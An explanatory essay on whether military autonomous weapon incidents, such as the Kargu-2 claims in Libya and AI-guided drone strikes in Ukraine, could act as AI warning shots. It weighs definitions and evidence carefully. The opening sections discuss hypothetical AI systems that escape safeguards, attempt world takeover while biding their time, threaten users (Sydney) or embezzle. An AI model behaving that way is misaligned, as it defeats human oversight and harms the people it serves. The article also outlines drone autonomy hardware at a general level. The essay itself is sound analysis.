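# Military autonomous weapon incidents as possible AI warning shots

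## What is an AI warning shot, and which weapons count as autonomous?

An AI warning shot is an event, often a limited harm, that leads people to take a larger danger from AI seriously and act on it. The phrase comes from writing on AI safety, where many people doubt that governments will restrain AI because of arguments alone and expect that something will have to go wrong first. War is an obvious place to look for such an event because armies already own weapons that find and strike targets without a person controlling them, and the public has learned from decades of films to fear armed machines.

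Weapons that chose their own targets have reportedly killed people already. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, quotes a UN report on the war in Libya that described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability. Similar reports have come out of Ukraine. Yet no such event has become a turning point in public opinion on AI. How puzzling that is depends on how one defines "warning shot" and "autonomous weapon", and people use both terms loosely.

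### What people mean by a warning shot

*What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on the online guide AISafety.info, traces the term's first use in the AI safety literature to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a broad and a narrow usage. The broad usage covers any AI-caused event that raises concern, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, operators might stop an AI system's attempt to break out of its safeguards. The narrow usage requires a disaster on the scale of mass death. Some writers reserve "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes later catastrophes less likely, and call anything milder a "warning sign", which can include a very persuasive book.

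Authors switch between these senses, sometimes within a page. *Warning shots* (2026), a blog post that argues against waiting for a disaster, starts with the kind of catastrophe people usually have in mind, such as Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks, and then discusses "less harmful warning shots" that only draw attention.

Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (March 2020) sets the most demanding definition. It asked an online forum for events that would make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. A substantial fraction meant that more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical or dismissive would have to change their minds. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as smart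 as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. Kokotajlo did not think this plausible, because the range between too weak to do frightening damage and strong enough to win is narrow, and an AI within it would probably realise this and bide its time.

The longest reply objected that the bar was too high. By that measure, COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for worse pandemics, and perhaps no event would be one for any existential risk. The respondent expected many smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees that embezzle, AI assistants that threaten their users and AI soldiers that desert. Kokotajlo answered that a sceptic could dismiss each of these as an isolated case, far from a takeover. But he agreed that events that convince a tenth of the sceptics deserve attention too, and that a series of minor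 events that gradually convinces most of them has the same effect as one large event.

COVID-19 is a useful test of the definitions. AISafety.info says it could count as a warning shot about biological risk because it exposed how badly the world was prepared. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that argues for halting frontier AI development, agrees that it looked like one but points out that governments did not use it to ban research that makes viruses deadlier. Millions died and the whole world paid attention, yet on that account governments did not take the most obvious preventive step. Alarm and action therefore have to be measured separately, including for drone incidents.

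Battlefield incidents can warn of two different dangers. A drone that kills the wrong people might alarm the public about weapons that kill without a human decision, and it might also alarm them about AI in general, including future systems that nobody could control. People can easily become alarmed about the weapons without becoming alarmed about AI. If Anyone Builds It argues that any AI disaster that could serve as a warning almost has to involve a fairly dumb AI, and that AI companies may then blame the user, or blame the AI's dumbness and call for smarter AI. The software in a small drone fits that description, since it is among the least capable kinds of AI.

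### Is the idea circular?

The essayist Gwern thinks the notion of an AI warning shot is confused. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact" and gives the example of soldiers at a checkpoint who fire to warn an approaching car. If the car stops, they fired a warning shot. If it keeps coming and they kill the people in it, the press reports a shooting. Strictly speaking, an event counts as a warning shot only if nothing terrible happened, so anyone can say that nothing terrible was ever going to happen. Some people see the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as narrow escapes, while others think they show that the danger was overblown, since no city burned.

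Gwern's AI example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users. People found the threats funny because Sydney plainly could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and the next chatbot to act that way was no longer news. Gwern compares this to what accident investigators call the normalisation of deviance, in which small faults pass without consequence, people have reasons to ignore them, and they are listed as warnings only in the report on the eventual explosion. More broadly, normalisation is the process by which gradual steps make something once shocking seem ordinary. Gwern thinks a promise to worry about AI after a warning shot is circular, because only an event that convinces people would count as the warning shot.

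This objection is strong against putting off a decision until a warning shot arrives, because people who do so have not settled what would count as one. It is weaker against the term as a historian might use it. AISafety.info notes that the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 marked a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk, and a historian can check that without first deciding how dangerous reactors are.

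There are at least two ways to avoid this circularity for events that have not happened yet. A contributor to the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed getting politicians or military leaders to agree in advance to treat a specified event as a tipping point. Another way is to list the features an event would need to change minds, then ask which events have them.

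### Eight conditions

In 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development drew up such a list, with eight conditions. They grade possible events on only the first seven, because the eighth depends mostly on politics and hardly at all on the event.

- Likely: the event has a realistic chance of happening. A cyberattack that stops a fuel pipeline passes, since criminals managed that in the United States in 2021 without advanced AI.
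- Timely: it comes while people can still prevent the larger harm. A smoke alarm that goes off once the stairs are burning fails.
- Visceral: it makes an impression. The 2021 pipeline attack led to queues and panic buying at petrol stations, while a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours is little remembered outside the security world.
- Sudden: its effects arrive together, so that the public has a shared moment. A stock market crash does this and ten years of slowly falling wages do not.
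- Unexpected: it contradicts what the audience believed. One more AI-written scam email surprises nobody, but an office assistant program that emptied its employer's bank account unprompted would.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI, and not only a person or a state, caused the harm. An epidemic from a virus that somebody designed with AI could fail here, because the virus might look natural.
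- Productive of backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development or deployment. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted hack and responds by buying AI defences shows the opposite reaction.
- An available response: a worked-out policy exists, with advocates in a position to push it. If Anyone Builds It gives a grim example, the American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks as their occasion.

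Some of these criteria can conflict. If an event is likely enough for specialists to predict it, the public may have heard the prediction too, in which case the event would not surprise them. Whether an event meets the attribution criterion depends on what people believe about AI's role, which may be very different from the role it actually played.

The backlash condition is the most open to dispute because it assumes a particular goal. People who want to stop the development of more powerful AI need hostility to AI, so they would see an accident that only leads an army to test its drones more carefully as having achieved nothing. A general or an arms-control lawyer may consider the same accident an effective warning. Under the definition at the start of this section, people need only take a larger danger seriously and act, so a weapons treaty or a stricter testing rule would count. Backlash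 against AI is a harder test, and an incident can meet the definition without causing it.

The conditions also do not fully answer Gwern's objection. One can judge in advance whether an event would be sudden, but whether it will surprise people or turn them against AI depends on the people.

### Which weapons are autonomous?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something (heat, shape, speed, sound, a radar signal) that matches a stored "target profile". The profile describes a general type of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, rather than one particular vehicle. The person who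 launches the weapon therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

The laws of war require commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC therefore concludes that a commander who does not know which attack will happen must judge every possible attack across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

American policy uses nearly the same test. According to a Federation of American Scientists report from the time, the Pentagon's first directive on the subject, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the test. International forums, however, have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous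 weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. This is a problem for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss these weapons, because its members decide by consensus.

The ICRC and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons by what they do, regardless of how sophisticated they are. The ICRC says that an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and counts land mines as a crude example. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, points out that militaries have relied on autonomous weapons for decades. Examples include the Phalanx, a system that many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar signals.

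If the definition is taken literally, a claim that an autonomous weapon has killed a person for the first time cannot be right, because mines did that generations ago. A weapon that moves about, searches a wide area and attacks people, or vehicles that might be carrying civilians, would be new. Apart from mines, armies have mostly used the older systems against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour the user cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

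### One drone mission, flown four ways

News reports apply terms like "AI drone" and "killer robot" to at least four arrangements. A hypothetical drone crew has orders to stop military supply trucks on a stretch of road behind enemy lines. Its drone carries a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, and destroys itself when it hits its target.

In remote piloting, the pilot watches the video, spots a truck, decides to attack it and steers the drone until impact. The pilot can turn away almost until the final second, for example if a school bus pulls alongside. This requires a radio link that holds the whole time. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this link as the critical weakness of today's drones, because most of them crash or drift off course when jamming or a hill blocks the signal. It also says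 that a single small drone has a crew of three to six people.

Terminal guidance deals with the jamming. The pilot still finds the truck and marks it on the screen seconds before the strike, perhaps a few hundred metres out, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it. If the link drops after that, nobody can call the attack off, and the software might lose the truck and fix on the bus beside it. That would be a failure to follow the pilot's choice, because the design still leaves target selection to the pilot. The ICRC does not count "locking on" to a target already chosen as enough to make a weapon autonomous.

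Targeting decision support software analyzes surveillance video, intercepted signals and older reports before the drone takes off, and proposes targets. It might list forty vehicles in order of importance. An officer approves the third, and a pilot strikes it, possibly hours later and with what may be an ordinary bomb. How well the officer's approval works as a check depends on how long the officer spends on it and what other information is available. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can reduce the approval to a formality. The ICRC leaves these tools out of its definition as well.

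When the weapon itself selects the target, the crew loads a profile of a military truck, marks out a stretch of road, sets a time limit and launches the drone. The drone flies up and down the road until its camera finds something that fits the profile, and then it dives. Nobody chooses the specific vehicle, and if it is a bus that fits the profile, perhaps nobody sees it. Of the four missions, only this one clearly meets the ICRC and Pentagon definitions.

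The type of drone is not enough to establish which mission it flew. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target, could fly several of these missions, and the ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy call for using them that way. A change of orders would make such a weapon count as autonomous with no change to its hardware.

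The definition of an autonomous weapon may also change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, and CSIS wants the new definition to include software that assigns targets and directs other weapons, once it can do so without an operator. This proposal has some merit. If the software sends a target list straight to the drones without an officer's approval, no person has chosen the targets, even though each drone is only flying to a target it was given. Decision support in which an officer approves each target in a few seconds comes uncomfortably close to this.

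This makes incidents hard to classify from the outside. Footage of a drone diving at a truck looks much the same whether a pilot steered it, a pilot marked the truck and the drone steered itself from there, or the drone found the truck by itself. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know how the crew had set the drone for that flight and whether it still had a radio link, which may not be clear from a wreck or a few seconds of video.

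## Did an autonomous drone attack people in Libya in 2020?

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from the civil war in Libya. It rests on two paragraphs of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the UN panel that investigates breaches of the Security Council's arms embargo and other sanctions on the country. The panel reported that the government side had used drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not report that any particular drone had chosen its own target or killed anybody. Both may have happened, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

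### The retreat from Tripoli

In April 2019, forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar attacked the capital, Tripoli, which the UN-recognised Government of National Accord held. Turkey supported the government, while Russia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and others helped Haftar. By the end of the year neither side could advance. Haftar had the better air force, and his Pantsir S-1s, vehicles that carry anti-aircraft missiles, easily shot down the government's few Turkish drones.

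Turkey signed a military agreement with the government in November 2019 and soon gave it the military advantage. According to the Panel, Turkey sent frigates and air defences that kept Haftar's aircraft away, advisers who helped plan operations, and modern artillery. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. Government forces broke out of Tripoli, retook the western coast in April, and drove Haftar's troops from the outskirts of the capital by early June.

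According to paragraph 63 of the report, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" the supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Panel named two groups of weapons, joined by the word "or": unmanned combat aircraft, which are larger drones that crews fly by remote control, and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, along with other loitering munitions. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. In paragraph 64, it wrote that both groups of drones continually harassed the retreating units and that together they were very effective against the Pantsirs. Once the Pantsirs were out of action, Haftar's troops had no real protection from air attack.

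### What the Panel left out

A drone that does not require a data link can still have one, which its operator can use to pick the target. The sentence about programming therefore describes what the weapons could do but does not establish what any of them did. The Panel gave no date, place, target or death toll for any Kargu-2 attack. It wrote that piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, so piloted drones could have carried out any given strike. The two paragraphs also do not make clear whether Libyan or Turkish crews launched the Kargu-2s.

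Nothing in the Panel's report places a Kargu-2 strike in March 2020. Much of the press coverage still gave the attack a date, and the NPR story that WRVO (2021) carried placed it in a skirmish that month. Serraj announced the offensive in March, but the Panel wrote only that the drones struck "subsequently". Its table of embargo violations gives 27 May 2020 as the date on which it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya, though the drones may well have arrived before anyone spotted them.

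The evidence of deaths is just as slight. The Panel wrote that the Pantsirs "suffered significant casualties", which might mean wrecked vehicles, dead crews or both, and it attributed the casualties to the two groups of drones together. Some readers took the phrase more broadly, including the journalist James Vincent, who applied it to Haftar's forces as a whole in an article for The Verge. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by the law student Petra Rešlová for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints his article next to the Panel's original paragraphs, so the mistake is easy to see.

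The source of the autonomy claim is also unclear. Trimble, in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, an article for the trade publisher Aviation Week, traced it to a footnote that cites a single confidential source. But that footnote comes at the end of the sentence after the claim, which is about the jamming of Haftar's own drones. The Panel gave one general list of sources for its whole account of the fighting: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, its own analysis and comments on social media. An outsider cannot tell which of these supplied the claim about programming, or how that source knew.

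The Panel gave far more exact evidence when it had the material. To show that Turkey had shipped howitzers to Tripoli, it cited statements by three crew members of the cargo ship *Bana*, photographs of a howitzer on board and a fuel receipt from Tripoli port. It published nothing comparable about the drones' settings, and one likely reason is that it did not need to. As World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* points out, the Panel brought up the drone to fault Turkey for sending weapons to Libya at all, and a Kargu-2 under full human control would also have broken the embargo.

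### What could a Kargu-2 do?

STM, a Turkish state-owned defence company, makes the Kargu-2. According to the French defence analyst Olivier Dujardin in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, one person can operate it, it carries less than a kilogram of explosive, and it can fly for 30 minutes and up to 5 kilometres from its operator.

STM's 2021 marketing largely supported the Panel's description. The company advertised that the drone's machine learning software could handle fixed or moving targets, including people, and that the drone had both an autonomous and a manual mode. One of its videos showed a Kargu diving at a target in the middle of a group of mannequins.

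Dujardin inferred more modest capabilities from the company's promotional videos. The operator flies the drone from a tablet, and the software appears to recognise people and vehicles in the camera image. The operator picks one of them and the drone follows it. On a further order, the drone dives at the target by itself, while the link stays open so that the operator can call off the attack or make the drone destroy itself. If jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds, the dive continues. Dujardin compared this terminal guidance to that of an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, which also gets its target from a person. The Panel's phrase also included the word "find", and most of the dispute is about whether that word was accurate.

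STM denied that the drone had attacked people autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to the EurAsian Times. The trade press took this as a denial that the drone could attack autonomously at all, as in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim. He says in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that such an attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order.

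Neither denial is strong evidence. Güleryüz's account fits the videos but is hard to reconcile with the autonomous mode in STM's advertising. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and an obvious reason to play it down afterwards. Demir described Turkish military procedure, which Libyan crews may not have followed.

### From silence to headlines

The UN published the report in March 2021, and for more than two months hardly anyone noticed the passage. In late May, the journalist David Hambling wrote about it in New Scientist, and Zachary Kallenborn, who studied drone warfare at the University of Maryland, wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Both were careful not to present an autonomous attack as an established fact. New Scientist wrote in its headline that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously, and Kallenborn's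 article is titled *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly* (2021).

Only some of the coverage that followed kept the caveats. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (29 May 2021) noted that it was unclear whether anyone had died. The technology site CNET presented the attack as fact in its headline, which Slashdot repeated in *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*. The retreat had happened about a year earlier, and readers had no named victim or particular strike to picture.

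Kallenborn argued that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon doing so. He thought the report "heavily implies" such deaths without stating them, and cited the line about the Pantsirs, which is weak support for the reasons above. In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), he said that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but that it was not clear whether it had selected its own target or harmed anyone while acting autonomously. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said the question came down to whether a single Kargu-2 operator decided to use the autonomous mode against people.

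Kallenborn thought this mattered because of how such a weapon recognises its target. Older loitering munitions mostly home in on radar signals, so they are unlikely to target a child walking down the street, but software that classifies camera images could mistake the child for a soldier. Retreating troops pose a further problem because some will be wounded or trying to surrender, and the laws of war protect both. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, suggests that software might detect a soldier who drops a weapon but could miss one who is unconscious. It adds that a commander who uses a system known to be unable to spare such people may in effect be ordering that no one be spared, which is illegal.

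### The sceptics

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubted that Libya was a turning point. She told The New York Times that the Panel had not established how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it or what difference it made. Loitering munitions were not new, and several manufacturers already claimed theirs could act autonomously.

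The Panel's own table supports Franke on this. It also lists a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s, among the weapons that reached the government side. A Harpy can circle for hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects, so it selects its own target in the ICRC's sense, without machine learning. The Pantsir has a radar, and if somebody launched a Harpy at one, then an autonomous weapon did attack Haftar's crews, but the headlines were about a different drone. This is speculation, since the Panel described no such strike. A Harpy also would not explain the Pantsirs lost while their crews were relying on cameras to avoid jamming.

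Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, agreed that a Kargu-2 could work autonomously but saw no proof that one had. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

Dujardin went furthest and called the scenario not credible. His best argument is that for the Panel to know a drone was flying without a link, someone nearby would have needed equipment to intercept radio signals and prior knowledge of the drone's frequencies. He thinks the Panel probably extrapolated from STM's brochures. That is plausible, though the Panel's confidential military sources might have included somebody who knew how the crews set up their drones. His other arguments are weaker. He sees little use for a drone without a link, but jamming gives armies a strong reason to want one. He also suggests that the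 Panel may have slanted its account to push states into regulating military AI, but he offers no evidence, and a passing mention deep in a sanctions report would be an odd way to do that.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, judged it "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* guesses that the drones could tell people from cars and buildings but could not set priorities or change tactics, which would make them "not quite killer robots" but not quite dumb weapons either. They could still count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Whichever mode the crews used, UNIDIR expects the first users of such weapons to be groups willing to try unreliable technology with little concern for bystanders, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing it.

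### What would settle it?

The best evidence would be a flight log from the drone or the operator's tablet, if either kept one. It could show which mode the crew had chosen, whether a person had marked a target and whether the link was working at the moment of impact. The drone blows itself up, so its own log would probably be destroyed. The tablet stays with the crew, and the crews in Libya were on the winning side, so their tablets were unlikely to be captured. Turkey, which supplied the weapons, either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms shipments or did not answer them in detail.

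As with other drones, wreckage and eyewitnesses would probably not reveal whether the drone was operating autonomously. An intact memory chip might show what the software could do, though UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides does not always settle that. A radio intercept could also mislead, because a lack of signals in the last seconds of flight would fit both a drone that was finding its own target and one that lost its link after the operator had picked the target.

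The remaining source of evidence is the people who flew the drones. They could explain whether the crew marked each target or gave the drone an area to search, and investigators could check the answer against the logs. But operators were hard to reach, because the pandemic restricted the Panel's travel and it got to Libya only in late November 2020, months after the retreat. An operator who talked would also have been admitting to using weapons that had entered the country illegally.

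No log or account from a named operator appears to have come out since, and the later cases in Ukraine are better documented. The drone, however, has changed. In July 2025, STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus that flew in formation by themselves and attacked "designated targets", though a person may have designated them. In 2026, STM (2026) reported that Güleryüz, who had insisted in 2021 that an operator had to press a button, announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus with live ammunition at a Turkish military exercise, which he called a world first. That makes it easier to believe that a Kargu could attack without an operator today, but it does not show what the software could do in 2020 or how anyone in Libya used it.

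## Whom have autonomous drones killed in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence of autonomous attacks than the fighting in Libya did, including one case in which the victims have been named. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators say it carried software for selecting its own final target, but it hit a wall before reaching one. A Ukrainian supplier has also said that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier, though his account has not been publicly corroborated. In December 2026 Russian drones killed at least 15 people in Kyiv in two days, and a Ukrainian presidential adviser thinks jamming had forced the drones to rely on their own guidance systems. It is unclear how far those drones selected their own targets.

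### Why jamming pushes both armies towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone relies on a radio link to its pilot and on satellite navigation. Both armies jam these signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot's link often fails even without jamming in the last seconds, when the drone drops low to strike. An army can switch frequencies, but the enemy soon finds the new ones. It can also use drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range. Software that lets the drone operate without a signal is a more lasting solution.

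Engineers have added this software in steps, and each step takes little hardware. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and AIN, a technology news site, starts with navigation by camera. The drone finds its position without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with a processor of similar age, in a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, is now powerful enough to do it and costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia fits a module of this kind, called Susanin, to several of its drones.

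A computer of the same class can handle terminal guidance. A New York Times report on the fighting in 2025, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, describes how a Ukrainian Bumblebee drone continued its attack on a warehouse in Borysivka after its crew lost control of it. Its software kept the building in view and adjusted the drone's heading and speed. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting an outside wall and exploding. Human-controlled drones had missed the same target. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers, but one of the Ukrainians expected them to move out.

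A drone needs a somewhat better computer to find targets itself. One option is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars and can detect and classify objects in a camera image. In theory, an operator then confirms the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that an army can skip this step without new hardware or software.

Jamming makes it tempting to let drones attack without an operator's approval, because the operator can only confirm a target over the link that the enemy is jamming. The problem is worse deep behind the front, where an army needs satellite internet such as Starlink or a chain of relays to approve targets. Without either, a long-range drone can only hit coordinates known before launch, while a drone that recognises targets could also hunt moving vehicles. The study argues that even a 25% error rate would hardly matter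 because the drones are so cheap and numerous, but this is true only if the attacker does not care what the other quarter of them hit.

### What is in mass use and what is still being tested?

Terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish an attack by itself, is in mass use in late 2026. In January, Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian news site's digest of New York Times reporting, already described such drones as increasingly common at the front. Drones that choose their own targets are mostly still in testing, though the Kyiv attacks may mean that this is changing. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of another Times investigation, reported that as of August, armies had used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance.

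Russia is testing drone autonomy in combat. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run target-recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. On the battlefield, the drones appeared to select their own targets and use painted markings to stay together. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov says that another drone, the MS001, identifies targets without coordinates and strikes without outside commands. The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

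CSIS also found that new Russian designs often start outside the official defence industry, and that Russia scales them up only once they have worked in battle. This makes tests hard to separate from attacks, since an experimental drone endangers the people under it as much as a finished one would.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Crimea is well behind Russian lines, where pilots have difficulty staying connected to their drones. Meduza noted in late August that nobody had reported deaths from attacks there with these systems.

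In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that Russian developers had used general-purpose AI to write software for attack drones. Models of that kind are far too large to run on a drone's computer, but they may let small teams write guidance software that once needed specialists. The finding also connects the drones to the more capable kind of AI that people worried about catastrophe have in mind.

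### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in the east of the country. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The test used ten quadcopters with no video or control link, so nobody could see what they were about to attack or call them off. The crews had set them to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the article. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls this setting "Terminator mode".

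If this is accurate, it is a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon than anything in the UN report on Libya, because people chose the area and the drones selected the targets inside it. A target profile of "anything" is about as broad as possible, and would include people who were wounded or surrendering and any civilians who had stayed behind.

The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a supplier in the Ukrainian drone industry, who was in a position to know about such a test and let New Scientist name him. Many governments and lawyers would condemn what he described, so someone seeking good publicity for Ukraine would probably have left it out. But a supplier benefits if buyers believe that his industry's autonomous drones have worked in combat, and few people could contradict him about a secret test.

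Most details of the test remain uncorroborated, including how many soldiers died and whether the drones killed them. Artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers in the same area around Chasiv Yar, where the fighting was heavy. The quadcopters sent back no video, so any proof of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone overhead, the Ukrainian unit that ran the test or Russian casualty records. Small Wars Journal still wrote "if confirmed" two months after the story came out.

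### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia strike is far better documented. The main account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August 2026 (Kramer, 2026). It relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of Russian drones in the city.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukrainians had already found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna when Russia sent waves of drones at the city on 6 July. The drones included Molniyas, small aircraft that look like model aeroplanes. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal.

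The Russian operators programmed the drone before launch to fly to a particular petrol station. It carried stored pictures of the terrain to keep it on course. Near the station, its software was supposed to search the camera image for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, which The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies as propane tanks.

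The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching them. The blast and shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student who was running away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The Ukrainian experts gave several reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering them. But a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a link, as cruise missiles have done for decades, so the silence alone does not show that the drones selected their own targets. Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers inside. These are powerful enough to recognise targets, but a drone might carry one only to navigate by camera.

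The strongest evidence is the software. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the Ukrainian experts could look at the terrain pictures and read the code. They said the code showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only flies to coordinates would not need to recognise such objects. However, the only public account of the code comes from these experts, who work for one side in the war.

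Several drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed two of them to the reporters, who photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The company said that it does not sell them in Russia but cannot trace every unit sold through a reseller. Ukrainian military intelligence had reported the same computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, less than two weeks before the article appeared.

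Investigators say they examined the drone that killed the three people, but the published photographs show the inside of other drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed them does not appear in the Times article. It is reasonable to assume that drones flying together in radio silence carried similar equipment, but Russia might well send different versions of an experimental drone in the same attack to compare them. Even so, the UN panel published far less evidence about Libya.

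### Did the software cause the deaths?

"AI drone kills three civilians" is probably a true description of what happened in Zaporizhzhia, but there is no evidence for its implication that a machine decided to kill these people. Russian operators chose the city and the petrol station and launched a weapon that nobody could recall. They left software to steer the drone and select an aiming point at the station. The software had apparently learned to detect propane tanks, and the three people died because the drone hit something else on the way.

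It is unclear whether the drone had selected a target when it crashed. The Insider writes that the drone chose one by itself during the last stretch of the flight, but Kramer writes that it hit the wall while trying to navigate towards the petrol station, which could have happened before the software recognised any tanks.

The target-selection software, which made the case news, may have had no effect on who died. A drone that simply flew to the station's coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working video link might have flown round the building, seen the people and turned away, or hit the station anyway. Had the drone reached the propane tanks, the explosion could easily have killed more people than the crash did. The deaths therefore look like the result of a navigation failure in a weapon that nobody could correct, during an attack that people had ordered on a place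 where civilians were likely to be.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone would still count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because no person had picked the specific tank. But a person had already chosen the petrol station, which left the drone very few possible targets, so in practice this was close to terminal guidance. The quadcopters near Bakhmut, as Kokhanovskyy described them, could search a whole area and attack whatever they found there.

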